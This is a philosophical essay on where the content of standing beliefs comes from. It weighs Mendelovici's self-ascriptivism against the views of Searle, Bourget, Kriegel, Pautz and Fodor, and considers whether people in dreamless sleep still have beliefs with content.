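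Mendelovici mentions a simpler view that needs no bearer, on which standing attitudes are dispositions to have the matching conscious attitudes. She prefers self-ascription because we don't regard everything we are disposed to think or want as ours. A driver, for example, may have a sudden desire to steer off the road and be disposed to have such desires repeatedly. Mendelovici says these are not among the driver's standing desires if the driver would not accept them as genuinely her own.

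The example works well for desires, but a parallel example for beliefs is harder to find. Someone might keep having the thought that she has left the oven on, although she remembers switching it off. We would not say that she believes it is on, because she does not judge that it is on when the thought comes to her. The view that standing beliefs are dispositions to judge already gives this result. For beliefs, then, intrusive thoughts give us little reason to add that the person must also accept the state as her own.

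### How believing differs from hoping

Someone who believes that George is a bachelor and someone who hopes that he is represent the same thing about George. Many philosophers say that the two states differ in their functional role, meaning how they interact with other states and with behaviour. Mendelovici prefers to treat the attitude as a further part of the content. On this view, called attitude representationalism, believing that it is raining is representing something like "it is true that it is raining", and wanting it to rain is representing something like "it is good that it is raining".

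She supports this with an argument adapted from Pearce. Suppose Sue bribes a recruiter, believing that a bribe would get her the job. We can understand why she does it if she wants the job, but not if, instead of wanting it, she merely believes she will get it. So her wanting the job explains what she does. But if wanting something just is being in a state with a certain functional role, it cannot also explain why the state has that role. According to Mendelovici, attitude representationalism does better. If Sue represents getting the job as good and represents that a bribe would get it, she can conclude that bribing the recruiter is good.

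People can believe that something is good, such as a cold shower, without wanting it. Mendelovici mentions Pearce's suggestion that desires represent their objects as "rewarding", and that beliefs never have this content. This distinguishes desires from beliefs, but a functional role theorist will suspect that "rewarding" is only a name for the power to motivate, which the content was supposed to explain.

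Mendelovici thinks that experience settles roughly which attitude a conscious state involves, and self-ascription supplies the details. A standing belief involves no experience, so its attitude has to come entirely from self-ascription. Ana believes, rather than just hopes, that George is a bachelor because belief is the attitude she would ascribe to herself. The attitude can be indeterminate too, so there may be no fact about whether someone believes that she will lose her job or only fears it.

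### Accepting that one believes and accepting a content

Mendelovici has described the disposition in different ways. In the 2018 definition, Ana must be disposed to accept that she has a state with a certain content. The main example in the 2020 paper is a disposition to accept that you believe that George is a bachelor, which specifies the attitude as well as the content. In both versions, Ana would accept a claim about her own mind. *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions* instead describes a disposition to accept a content "as your own upon entertaining it". On the face of it, Ana could do this just by thinking that the tower is in Paris and agreeing.

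The difference affects who has which beliefs. Churchland holds that, strictly speaking, nobody believes anything. Presumably he would agree that snow is white but would deny, after any amount of reflection, that he believes it. He seems to have no standing belief that snow is white on the 2020 wording, but he does on the later one, which is surely the better result. The later wording also seems easier for young children to meet, since they may agree that the dog is outside before they have any idea what a belief is.

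This has a drawback, because the argument from stop signs concerned ascribing a content to a thing. When Ana judges that the tower is in Paris, she ascribes a location to the tower and nothing to herself. If accepting a content as one's own is only judging it to be true, then Ascriptivism does not apply. The view would also be hard to distinguish from Strawson's, on which having a belief is being disposed to have the conscious thought. Like Strawson's, it would face Schiller's objection that people can believe things they are not disposed to judge.

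So "as your own" has to add something to judging. The intrusive desires suggest that Ana might need some sense that the thought belongs with the rest of what she thinks, which would not require the concept of belief. Mendelovici doesn't develop the point. She may not have intended any change, since she soon describes the same disposition as one to accept yourself as having the content, which is close to the 2018 wording. If that is what she means, she keeps the argument from stop signs, but the problem about Churchland returns.

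### What kind of representation this is

Mendelovici holds that derived representation, unlike intentionality, is relative to an ascriber and sometimes indeterminate. Ana's belief represents that the tower is in Paris only for Ana, but her friend can still correctly say that she thinks so, because the friend is reporting what the belief represents for Ana. Similarly, the pebble is valuable only to Ana, but it is a fact that it is valuable to her, and her friend can report that fact.

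In *Reply to Philip Woodward's Review of The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, Mendelovici (2019) says that derived representation need not play any interesting psychological role, which is a further reason for keeping the two apart. She thinks it lets us target contents beyond our immediate awareness, and that these contents are a core part of how we understand ourselves and other people as representing subjects. She explains unconscious processing mostly in terms of states that carry information and play functional roles.

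In the same reply, she partly agrees with Woodward that whether we call derived representation a kind of intentionality is a matter of notation. Her book, according to Stratman, even recommends self-ascriptivism as the best fallback for defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory who want to accept derived intentionality. Someone could therefore accept the whole mechanism and call herself a derivativist. Woodward points out that this still leaves a real disagreement about what gives standing beliefs their contents.

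Mendelovici's slogan is that beliefs are self-verifying fictions. We make them up, but doing so brings them into existence, so it is true that we have them. She returns to her comparison with a refrigerator, which she says holds only what we have put there. When Ana takes herself to believe that the tower is in Paris, she exercises a disposition she already had. This disposition makes it true that she has the belief, so the belief does not begin when she tells herself that she has it. It is a fiction only in the sense that she would not have it if she were not disposed to ascribe it to herself.

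It follows that science is unlikely to show that we have no beliefs. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker held that we can know that people have beliefs without waiting for researchers to find them in the brain, because beliefs are indispensable to our everyday practices. Mendelovici agrees with the conclusion, but on the grounds that ascribing a belief to oneself is all it takes to have it. A discovery about how memory works could not show that Ana has no belief about the tower, unless it showed that she lacks the disposition. But this also means that the existence of her belief tells us little about how her mind works. Mendelovici accepts this and calls the psychological reality of beliefs "fairly shallow".

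### Whether the account is too easy and too demanding

Mendelovici considers the worry that her conditions are too demanding in one way and too easy in another. Ana can represent a content that goes beyond her experience only if she is able to specify it, but once she has ascribed it to herself, she does not need to do anything else. Mendelovici accepts both points but thinks the conditions are as demanding and as easy as they should be. Similarly, a stop sign means nothing to someone who takes it to mean nothing, but it means "stop" to her as soon as she takes it to mean that.

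Indirect ascription makes the account less demanding than it sounds. A patient who has no idea what arthritis is can still believe that she has it, because she can specify it as the disease her doctor calls "arthritis".

The ease of ascription is more of a problem. Suppose that, in a game of charades, Ana lets herself stand for the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. According to Ascriptivism, she now represents that proposition, at least for herself and for the other players, but she obviously doesn't believe it. Mendelovici can explain why, since Ana would not accept that she believes it, and having a content is different from standing for one. But then the examples that make ascription look easy are a poor guide to belief. Declaring that a salt shaker is a getaway car is enough to make it represent one, but Ana cannot acquire a belief by declaring that she has it. She has to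 take herself to have the belief already, and it is much less obvious that doing so could give her the belief.

Mendelovici also gives an argument for her conditions that does not depend on signs. If people could represent contents they could not specify or recognise as their own, she says, we might blame or praise them for beliefs utterly foreign to them. They might also have inconsistent beliefs that they would reject if they knew of them. Her account avoids this by giving people the right amount of control over the part of the mind that we assess as rational or irrational.

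This control is more like a veto than a choice. Nothing counts as Ana's standing belief if she would disown it on reflection, but she could not decide to be disposed to accept that the tower is in Rome. Whether this is an advantage depends on how one judges cases like that of a man who treats women as less competent than men but sincerely denies believing that they are. Anyone inclined to say that he has a sexist belief, and to blame him for it, will think that Mendelovici has given him too much control.

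## Views on which standing beliefs have real content

Many philosophers think that Ana's belief really is about Paris while she peels potatoes, whether or not she would ascribe that content to herself. Some of them accept the phenomenal intentionality theory and try to explain the belief's content in terms of consciousness. Others think that a state can have content that doesn't depend on consciousness.

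### Content from the subject's own thoughts

John Searle belongs to the first group. On his view, Ana believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because she is disposed to think so consciously, and her belief gets its content from the thoughts she is disposed to have. In a passage that Kriegel quotes, Searle wrote in 1992 that every unconscious intentional state is "at least potentially conscious". His main target was cognitive science, and in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) he argued against explaining people's abilities by mental states that could never become conscious. Standing beliefs meet this requirement, since Ana can call hers to mind whenever she likes.

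Searle's argument concerns aspectual shape, his term for the way a state represents its object. The Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure in the world in 1900, but Ana may not know that. If so, she believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without believing that the tallest structure of 1900 is in Paris, although the same tower would make both beliefs true. This difference remains when she is thinking about something else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, Searle held that only consciousness could determine a state's aspectual shape, and that unconscious physical or functional facts could not. An unconscious belief must therefore get its aspectual shape from the conscious thoughts the person is disposed to have.

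Strawson could accept the example but resist the conclusion. Ana is disposed to have one thought and not the other, and the two dispositions really do differ even if neither has any content. A functional role theorist could say that Ana has stored two separate descriptions and has never linked them. Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle's notion of aspectual shape already assumes consciousness, and that the argument fails if the notion assumes less.

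In *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, Bourget (2010) gives a similar account of standing beliefs. He says he would not count as believing that monkeys like bananas unless he were disposed to think so, with a certain conviction, when suitably prompted. Unlike Searle, he emphasises that the thought's content may itself be derived. Suppose Ana believes that the tower is made of puddled iron but has no idea what puddled iron is. Her thought is about puddled iron because she uses the words as engineers do, so its content derives partly from what engineers think. Her standing belief derives its content from that thought, and may be several steps removed from any experience.

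Bourget points out that when we talk about what people believe, we almost always mean beliefs they are not thinking of at the time. A theory on which such beliefs have no content therefore denies content to most of what we call belief. He also argues that even conscious beliefs depend on dispositions. When a stick half in water looks bent to you, you represent it as bent, but you may not believe that it is. Adding a feeling of conviction would not be enough to turn this representation into a belief, because a claim can feel right for a moment without your believing it. Belief seems to require dispositions to have further thoughts and feelings.

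If Bourget is right, conscious and standing beliefs have more in common than eliminativists suggest. But his argument is about what makes a state a belief, not what gives the state its content. An eliminativist can agree that Ana's conscious thought counts as a belief partly because of her dispositions, and still say that it is about Paris because of its phenomenal character alone.

Mendelovici rejects both accounts because she denies that one state can pass intentionality to another. She also thinks derived representation requires ascription, so in her view the disposition Searle describes would not give Ana's belief any kind of content.

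### Content from ideal interpretation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kriegel holds that a non-phenomenal state has a certain content just in case an ideal interpreter is disposed to ascribe that content to it. The interpreter only has to be possible. It is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world except which states have derived content, since knowing that would make the account circular. Given what Ana has read and what she says and does, the interpreter would conclude that she believes the tower is in Paris. Ana does not need to be disposed to have any particular thought. The belief's content still comes from consciousness, but the interpreter's rather than Ana's.

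This account is attractive partly because it also covers active unconscious states, such as the shopper's belief that the market sells food. An interpreter can ascribe both kinds of state to make sense of what someone does.

Mendelovici objects, as in her pen example, that ascribing a content to something gives it that content only for the ascriber. Kriegel could answer that the interpreter discovers, rather than decides, what Ana believes. But then facts about Ana must make the interpreter right, and it is hard to see why those facts could not give her the belief by themselves.

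Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, relies more directly on such facts. He starts from David Lewis's theory that people believe and want whatever the best interpretation of them includes. On a good interpretation, a person's beliefs and desires make sense of what she does, and her beliefs are reasonable given her evidence. Pautz argues that Lewis had no satisfactory account of evidence. Ana's evidence depends on her experiences, and Pautz does not think causes and functions can explain what experiences represent. So he takes sensory experiences and their contents as basic and applies Lewis's method to everything else, including standing beliefs. On this view, which he calls phenomenal functionalism, Ana believes the tower is in Paris because that belief is part of the best interpretation of her, given all her past experiences and the functional facts about her.

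The experiences are needed to rule out bizarre interpretations. For instance, one could interpret all of Ana's thoughts as thoughts about numbers, so that her belief about the tower was really about arithmetic. This interpretation would be bad because what she has seen and heard gives her no evidence for such claims about numbers. But in a community of creatures without experiences, nobody would have this sort of evidence, so nothing would make the numerical interpretation worse than the ordinary one. Pautz concludes that such creatures would have no beliefs with determinate contents. He can therefore explain why Ana's belief depends on consciousness even though it involves no experience. It depends on the experiences she has had over her whole life, and no single thought has to match it.

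In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici groups Pautz with Kriegel and argues that nobody has a content just because a theory, applied to her, would ascribe it. The comparison with a pen works less well against Pautz, because his "best interpretation" is whichever assignment of contents best fits the facts about Ana, whether or not anybody makes that assignment. Mendelovici also says that her own view can more easily allow for irrational people, since interpretivists look for the beliefs that make people's behaviour rational. Pautz can reply that the best interpretation only has to do better than its rivals, so it can include some irrational beliefs. The bigger gap in his theory, which he admits, is that he has not said what makes an interpretation best.

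Mendelovici allows that it can be useful to interpret people as having beliefs. When that is all there is to having a belief, she calls it a folk-psychological-belief. She denies that having one involves representing anything.

### Dispositions and stored representations

Eric Schwitzgebel explains belief by a much wider set of dispositions than Searle does, though he is not defending a theory of where content comes from. As Mendelovici describes his view, they include dispositions to act and speak in certain ways, to draw inferences, and to have experiences such as surprise at conflicting evidence. Ana, who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, would travel there if she wanted to climb it, would infer that it is in France, and would be startled by a photograph of it next to the Colosseum. She has the belief to the extent that she has dispositions like these. Someone who has only some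 of them can be an in-between case.

A dispositionalist has a reason to say that Ana's belief has content. Her dispositions to travel to Paris and to be startled by a photograph have little in common, except that both make sense for someone who takes the tower to be in Paris. We need the proposition that the tower is in Paris to say what unites these dispositions, and a dispositionalist can hold that this is enough to make it the content of her belief.

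Mendelovici agrees that people have such sets of dispositions, which she calls trait-beliefs and compares to traits such as rudeness, which a person can have without representing anything. We can describe a trait-belief by saying that the person acts as if some proposition were true, but in Mendelovici's view the person does not thereby represent that proposition. She acknowledges that this reply depends on her argument that ascription is the only source of content beyond consciousness. Rudeness is an odd comparison because, unlike a belief, it cannot be mistaken. If someone had secretly moved the tower to Rome, Ana would be wrong about where it is, even while thinking about something else.

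Jerry Fodor thought that Ana's dispositions are effects of her belief and not the belief itself. For him, believing something is having a sentence in an inner "language of thought" that represents the proposition and plays the role of a belief. Philosophers often say that such a sentence is in the person's "belief box", a metaphor for how it interacts with her desires and with other inner sentences. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defended a view of this kind in 2018. On this view, Ana still believes that the tower is in Paris while she peels potatoes because the sentence is still in her belief box.

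On this picture, the sentence's content is meant to explain why one state leads sensibly to another. If Ana wants to see the tower and her inner sentence places it in Paris, the two together lead her to plan a trip to Paris, not Rome. Stored information seems to have such effects without any conscious reasoning. In *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, Woodward cites an experiment in which people listened to a sentence with a sound obscured. They reported the word "wheel" when they heard that the "–eel" was on the axle, and "peel" when it was on the orange. Woodward concludes that beliefs can have their effects unconsciously in virtue of their contents, before any disposition to self-ascribe them plays a role.

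The experiment shows that what people know can affect what they hear. But a learned association between the words "wheel" and "axle" might produce the same result, so it is less clear that the listeners were drawing on a belief about axles, let alone that the belief's content affected what they heard.

Mendelovici can accept almost everything in Fodor's picture of how the mind works. She allows that there may be a separate inner state for each of Ana's beliefs, and calls such a state an internal-state-belief. In her view, such a state is not sufficient for believing, because its role does not make it represent anything, and it is not necessary, because Ana might have the right dispositions without a matching stored item. Mendelovici thinks we probably have no stored item for many of the definitions we give when someone asks what we mean. We may produce them on the spot, since definitions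 seem to play little part in how people categorise things and draw inferences.

Woodward sketches a way to combine stored representations with the phenomenal intentionality theory. He suggests that conscious thought "programs" the brain, producing neural structures that encode its contents and imitate their role in reasoning. When Ana learned as a child where the tower is, she thought about it consciously, and the resulting structure now has the same content. Her belief would then get its content from a thought she once had, whereas for Searle its content depends on thoughts she is disposed to have. The two accounts could differ on things she has picked up without ever consciously thinking them, such as that the local bakery closes on Mondays. Searle can say that she already believes this if she is disposed to think it, but Woodward would need an earlier conscious thought as the source of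 the content.

### The parity problem

Mendelovici's replies all rely on the claim that a person can represent something only by experiencing it or by ascribing it to herself. Yet to represent a content, Ana need only be disposed to ascribe it to herself, and may never do so. If that disposition is enough, it is unclear why Searle is wrong to say that Ana's disposition to judge that the tower is in Paris gives intentionality to her belief.

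Mendelovici holds that neither of the two dispositions produces intentionality, and that a disposition to ascribe produces only derived representation. Searle will reject the theory behind this, but Mendelovici at least applies it consistently.

The same problem arises for derived representation. Ana is disposed to judge that the tower is in Paris, and she is also disposed to accept that she believes it. Both are dispositions to have conscious thoughts, so Mendelovici must explain why only the second gives Ana a content. This time Mendelovici cannot appeal to the nature of consciousness, because derived representation does not have to be conscious.

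In her 2020 paper, Mendelovici considers the simpler view that standing attitudes are just dispositions to have the matching conscious attitudes. If so, Searle would have identified what makes it true that Ana has her belief, and self-ascription would be unnecessary. Mendelovici prefers self-ascription because of the driver's intrusive desires, but that example does not show that a disposition to judge cannot have content.

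That reason concerns which dispositions belong among a person's attitudes, and Searle could answer it by adding that Ana has a standing belief only if she would also accept the thought as hers when it came to her. A museum curator can decide which paintings enter the collection without deciding what they depict. Similarly, Ana's acceptance could determine which of her dispositions count as beliefs, while their contents still came from the thoughts they produce.

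The comparison with a book's theme does not help here either. Mendelovici uses it to show that the content can belong to Ana as a whole, but the disposition to judge that the tower is in Paris also belongs to her as a whole, so Searle can say the same.

Mendelovici would do better to say that ascribing is special because it assigns a content to something, which Ana does not do when she judges where the tower is. But Mendelovici would still have to show that merely being disposed to ascribe a content is enough. Suppose a diner would let the salt shaker stand for a getaway car if the conversation turned to robberies. The salt shaker does not represent a car while everyone is still talking about the soup, so being disposed to ascribe a content to something is not always enough to give it that content.

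Mendelovici can reply that this diner is not yet disposed to accept that the salt shaker already stands for a car, whereas drivers are disposed to accept that a stop sign already means "stop". The distinction is fair, but drivers accept a meaning that other people gave the sign, and nobody gave Ana's belief a meaning in advance. If she would accept that she already believes the tower is in Paris, the natural explanation is that she would be recognising a belief whose content came from somewhere else. Mendelovici also describes a driver who thinks that stop signs mean "go", and this driver is not following anyone else's meaning. But the example will persuade only those who already think that taking something to have a meaning is enough to give it one.

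So Mendelovici has not shown that a disposition to ascribe can do something that a disposition to judge cannot. This does not show that Searle is right, because perhaps neither disposition gives Ana's belief a content. Strawson thinks that a disposition to judge does not put anyone in a contentful state, and he does not appeal to self-ascription either, so he has no parity problem.

### Whether the dispute is verbal

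According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminativists and derivativists may disagree partly about terminology. This seems right about Strawson and Searle, who explain Ana's belief by the same disposition. It fits Kriegel and Pautz less well, because Kriegel appeals to an interpreter's conscious states and Pautz appeals to Ana's whole history of experiences.

Woodward likewise thinks strong PIT appears to differ only in notation from "weak PIT", his name for moderate PIT. Searle's followers distinguish original from derived intentionality, while Mendelovici distinguishes intentionality from derived representation, and both sides consider the distinction important. Stratman had a similar worry about Mendelovici's definition, and Mendelovici grants that both kinds of representation fit a vague notion of "targeting a content".

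One way to test this is to fix the meaning of "intentional" and see whether Mendelovici and Searle still disagree. They can then agree without changing their views about Ana. If the word applies to anything that targets a content in this vague sense, Mendelovici can agree with Searle that Ana's belief is intentional while she peels potatoes. If it applies only to states that present something to the subject at the time, Searle can agree with Mendelovici that the belief is not intentional.

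They would still disagree about how much her belief and her conscious thought have in common, and that question is substantive whatever anyone calls the two states. Similarly, whether to call whales fish is partly a question about the word "fish", but whether whales are more closely related to cod than to cows is not. Mendelovici thinks that derived representation differs in nature from intentionality, because it is relative to an ascriber and can be indeterminate. Woodward notes that a follower of Searle could play down these differences, or could accept them and deny that Mendelovici's classification best accounts for them. He treats the size of the differences and the classification of the states as separate issues, which is why he does not count the choice between strong PIT and its rival as substantive.

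The parties also disagree about what makes it true that Ana has the belief. For Mendelovici it is what Ana would accept about herself, for Searle what she would consciously think, and for Fodor what she has stored. These normally go together, so Ana has the belief on all three accounts. The accounts can have different implications for other people, such as someone who sincerely judges one thing but acts on another (Peacocke's example) or someone who is not disposed to judge what she believes (Schiller's). Redefining "intentional" would not settle what these people believe.

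Some of this conflict might disappear if there is more than one kind of derived representation. Mendelovici told Woodward in correspondence that she does not see his account of stored content as a competitor to hers. Woodward accepts that they describe different kinds, hers depending on self-ascription and his on structures in the brain. But he thinks some kinds are more psychologically real than others, and believes Mendelovici would disagree. He holds that the content of a stored belief helps explain what people hear and how they react, whereas Mendelovici holds that the stored state's causal role can explain this without the state having any content.

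## Do sleeping people have beliefs?

After dinner Ana goes to bed and falls into a dreamless sleep. Her friend could still truly say that she thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. While she was peeling potatoes she was at least conscious of something, but now there is nothing it is like to be her. This suggests an argument against tying content to consciousness:

1. A person in dreamless sleep has many beliefs.
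2. To have a belief is to be in a state with content.
3. A person in dreamless sleep has no conscious states.
4. Therefore, some states have content while the person who has them is not conscious.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is compatible with moderate PIT. A sleeper's belief might get its content from conscious thoughts she had yesterday, or from thoughts she would have if she woke. The conclusion does contradict strong PIT if "content" here means intentionality, so eliminativists must either reject a premise or show that the word is ambiguous.

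The third premise may not be exactly right, because some researchers think people can have very simple experiences in dreamless sleep, such as a bare sense of time passing. This would not help an eliminativist much, because a sense of time passing is not about Paris, and the example could be changed to deep general anaesthesia, where there is no experience at all.

### Where the objection comes from

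Philosophers have often appealed to sleep in discussing belief, though usually against other theories. In his Gifford Lectures, Price discussed theories on which believing is a mental event, such as an act of assent. He argued that if believing were only that, we would lose our beliefs every night. But he thought defenders of any plausible theory of this kind could already reply that a sleeping man believes that Rome was founded in 753 BC because he would assent to this if he were thinking of it. Price concluded only that we often use "believe" for a disposition, and he took both sides to agree on that.

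Wittgenstein remarked in *Zettel*, a collection of his notes, that an interruption of belief would be a period of unbelief, and that sleep is not such a period. Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, makes a similar point against Hume's view that believing something is having a special feeling about it. He says people can believe something for many years without ever thinking of it.

Tim Crane goes further and holds that all belief is unconscious, according to the philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2016). On his view, thinking is a temporary act that may make a belief explicit but is not itself believing. He claims that one advantage of treating beliefs as dispositions is that we can keep them while asleep or unconscious.

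Strawson could accept nearly all of this. These arguments show that a belief can outlast the thoughts that express it, and he too explains this persistence by a disposition. Showing that a sleeper's belief has content requires a further argument.

Searle came closer to giving one in the early 1990s. He imagined a man in a dreamless sleep who believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, and asked what fact about the man makes this true. The only candidates seem to be facts about his brain. Searle did not think that such facts could by themselves determine how a state represents its object, so he concluded that the man's brain state counts as a belief because it can cause conscious thoughts. He used the sleeper to support a theory on which content depends on consciousness, while the objection is meant to show the opposite.

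In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle's argument is just that he can't think of anything else that would distinguish original intentionality from a fake. D. M. Armstrong offered another explanation of how a sleeping person can have beliefs. Armstrong analysed a belief as a state apt to cause a certain sort of behaviour, as Stoljar explains in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*. A state can be apt to cause behaviour without causing any, so Armstrong held that a completely unconscious person still has beliefs, though they cause nothing for the time being. A neural network similarly keeps its weights when nobody is running it.

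Bourget also uses the example of a sleeper. In a passage that Schiller quotes, he says that he counts as believing that monkeys like bananas "(while asleep)". Schiller's own example is Biggs, who believes that snow is cold even when he is asleep, taking a maths test or imagining hot snow. Schiller concludes that *if* the belief has intentionality, that intentionality does not consist in present experience. An eliminativist can accept this conditional and still deny that the belief has intentionality.

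Reviewers of Mendelovici's 2018 book have mostly raised problems other than the sleeping-person objection. Pautz, for instance, asks whether a child without language could have the dispositions Mendelovici requires. Stratman comes closest to the objection, although his example is a busy parent.

### Switching intentionality on and off

Stratman objects that, on Mendelovici's view, his belief about picking up his daughter at three o'clock would lose its intentionality whenever he turned to other work and regain it whenever he checked the time. He asks what mechanism could explain this. He thinks it would be simpler to say that such beliefs are always intentional or that they never are. Strong PIT is false if they always are, and if they never are, then most of a person's beliefs and desires are not intentional states, which he calls radically revisionary.

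Since Mendelovici treats the standing belief and the passing thought as two states, she can choose "never" for the standing belief. Eliminativists openly assert the consequence that Stratman finds revisionary. That consequence may be a good reason to reject their view, but his example does not make it any worse.

The example even supports counting two states. Stratman imagines thinking that he still has another hour before he needs to collect his daughter. That thought is true at two o'clock and false at half past two, but his belief about when school finishes need not change. Stratman (2022), in *The Limited Phenomenal Infallibility thesis*, has since argued that there are no occurrent beliefs. If he is right, the belief about his daughter never becomes occurrent, so the switch does not turn it on.

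The switch would also change less than he suggests. When he checks the time, he may be conscious only of some words and an image of the school gate. According to Mendelovici, a thought's reference to a particular person is usually something we ascribe to it, not something we experience. So much of what he is thinking would be derived even while he is having the thought consciously, and this part need not disappear when his attention moves elsewhere.

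If Stratman goes to bed on Sunday knowing about Monday's collection, he may sleep for eight hours without a conscious thought about it. We then have to say whether his belief has content during that time.

### Keeping the belief without the content

Plain eliminativists can accept the first premise and reject the second. Strawson's main example of someone whose brain contains no mental content was a man in dreamless sleep, yet Strawson was willing to say that the man has beliefs, because beliefs are dispositions and dispositions persist when nothing is happening. Price points out that a rubber band is elastic now partly because it would spring back if someone stretched it at two in the morning, even though nobody is likely to.

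Hacker also rejects the second premise, but for different reasons. He argues that believing is not a feeling, a mental state or a disposition. He observes, for example, that people can be in a state of excited expectation but not of excited belief. This is a good observation about English, but it is weak evidence here. We don't speak of a state of excited knowledge either, and it is hard to infer from that what is or isn't going on in someone who knows something. In any case, Strawson needs belief to be a disposition, so he can't adopt all of Hacker's view.

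Mendelovici cannot reject the second premise outright, because she uses "belief" for states that represent something. She can say instead that the argument uses "content" in two senses. If derived representation counts as having content, the conclusion is true but compatible with her theory. If only intentionality counts as having content, the second premise is false.

Voltolini can accept the conclusion, since he counts standing beliefs as intentional but not mental. He regards the distinction between being awake and being asleep as the most basic in the study of experience, because falling asleep means ceasing to have experiences. He therefore has to say that nothing mental is happening in Ana when she sleeps without dreaming, although she still has an intentional belief about the tower. This is less strange than it sounds, because he agrees with the objector that she has the belief and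 disagrees only about whether to call it mental.

### Does the sleeper keep the disposition?

Mendelovici's answer depends on whether Ana, while asleep, is disposed to ascribe the belief to herself. At first it seems that she isn't, because if her friend whispers "Do you think the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?", Ana will not accept anything.

Schiller suggests how those who explain beliefs by dispositions to judge could avoid this problem. They can say that *if* a believer were to consider the matter, she would judge that it is true, without saying that she is always in a position to consider it. Mendelovici could give the same answer, since she requires Ana to accept the content only after sufficient reflection, and Ana would have to be awake to reflect.

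However, this kind of conditional is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a clock beside Ana's bed shows seven. If she woke and considered the time, she would look at the clock and judge that it was seven. It does not follow that she believes this while asleep. C. B. Martin made the general point in 1994 using a dead wire fitted with a device that makes it live as soon as a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but the wire is not live beforehand. Waking up can similarly give Ana the disposition that the conditional was supposed to test for.

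Mendelovici can treat the clock like sums that people have never worked out, by requiring Ana to accept that she *already* had the belief. Ana would accept this about the tower but not about the time. But this requirement again makes self-ascription look more like recognising a belief than creating one.

#### Packed glasses and cold wax

Philosophers of dispositions also discuss the opposite kind of case, in which an object has a disposition but does not show it. In Mark Johnston's 1992 example, packing inside a fragile glass stops it from breaking when it is knocked. The glass is still fragile, but the packing *masks* its fragility. Perhaps sleep masks Ana's disposition in the same way, so that she is still disposed to accept that she believes the tower is in Paris, but cannot show it.

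Whether sleep is a mask depends on what is supposed to trigger the disposition. If the trigger is a question, the friend's whisper is like the knock on the glass, and sleep prevents the usual result. If the trigger is reflection, as Mendelovici's wording suggests, there is no need to treat sleep as a mask. Ana is not reflecting on the tower, so she is like a fragile glass that nobody has touched, just as she was while peeling potatoes.

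An objector could instead compare sleeping Ana to sealing wax, which Price mentions is adhesive only while it is hot and for a few seconds afterwards. Cold wax is not sticky, although it would become sticky if heated. Similarly, the objector could say, Ana is not disposed to ascribe anything to herself while she is asleep, although waking her would give her that disposition.

Suppose that Ben, who has never heard of the Eiffel Tower, is asleep like Ana. Waking changes them both in roughly the same way, and neither learns from it where the tower is. Yet once awake, Ana would say that she believes it is in Paris, but Ben would not. Whatever explains this difference was already there while they slept. Heating two sticks of wax reveals no such difference, since both become sticky.

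This does not quite refute the objector. Two cold sticks of different material might also differ in that only one would become sticky when heated, but we still wouldn't call that one sticky while it was cold. The comparison with Ben therefore shows that the part of Ana's disposition that concerns the tower persists, but not whether she also keeps the general ability to have conscious thoughts or only the ability to regain it. Ordinary usage favours saying that she keeps the general ability. We say that a sleeping woman speaks French and plays the piano, and it would be odd to insist that she loses these abilities when she falls asleep and regains them when she wakes.

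Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, recognises that claims about people's dispositions hold only other things being equal, and sleep is plausibly a case in which they are not equal. But philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask one of its own dispositions, and sleep is a condition of Ana herself, whereas the packing is separate from the glass. Mendelovici can avoid this dispute by making reflection the trigger, since she then does not need sleep to be a mask.

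Mendelovici's stop sign example also helps her here. Suppose everyone who uses a road with a stop sign is asleep. The sign surely still means something. If its meaning depends on what people accept, then they must still accept it while asleep, in whatever sense of "accept" is relevant. So someone who thinks ascription gives beliefs their content need not make an exception for sleepers, though the example does not show that this view is correct.

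#### When waking changes the answer

A disposition can also disappear because something has triggered it, in which case philosophers call it "finkish". Schiller considers whether this happens to Tom, who leaves his keys on an exercise bike and walks to his office as if they were in his pocket. If asked about them, he would realise that they were at the gym. One could say that Tom was disposed to judge that he had his keys until the question removed the disposition. Schiller doubts this, because in the cases David Lewis discussed in 1997, one thing triggers the disposition and a separate mechanism removes it, whereas Tom's introspection would have to do both.

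Suppose Ana goes to sleep thinking that she has locked the front door, but if someone woke her and asked, she would remember that she hadn't. Self-ascriptivism seems to imply that she does not believe the door is locked, at least if "sufficient reflection" includes remembering. Yet she is sleeping soundly because she believes it is locked. This is a real difficulty, but it has little to do with being unconscious, since she would also have remembered if someone had asked her while she was brushing her teeth.

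So self-ascriptivists can say that sleepers keep most of their beliefs, but they have to rely on some lasting difference between Ana and Ben that is not conscious. Fodor would say that this difference is the belief. Mendelovici has to answer him with her general case against stored content, which the example of sleep does not strengthen.

### Whether the intuition can be explained away

Eliminativists might instead question our reasons for thinking that sleepers are in contentful states. In *Propositional Attitudes as Self-Ascriptions*, Mendelovici says that we can lose our reason for a common-sense view if we can explain why people hold it, and why it is useful, without assuming that it is true. That is easy to do here. What Ana believed last night is an excellent guide to what she will say and do this morning, so it would be useful to keep ascribing those beliefs to her overnight whether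 or not she was in any contentful state while asleep.

As an attack on the first premise, this explanation would prove too much, because we describe people who are awake but distracted in the same way, and the description is useful for the same reason. If the explanation showed that Ana has no beliefs while she is asleep, it would also show that she believed nothing about Paris while she was peeling potatoes.

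It works better against the second premise. Nearly everyone would agree that a sleeping woman believes that her children are at home, but few people have any opinion about whether she is therefore in a state with content. Mendelovici trusts intuitions about what people represent in particular cases more than intuitions about which theory of content is correct. The judgement about the sleeping woman concerns a particular case, while the second premise is much closer to a theory.

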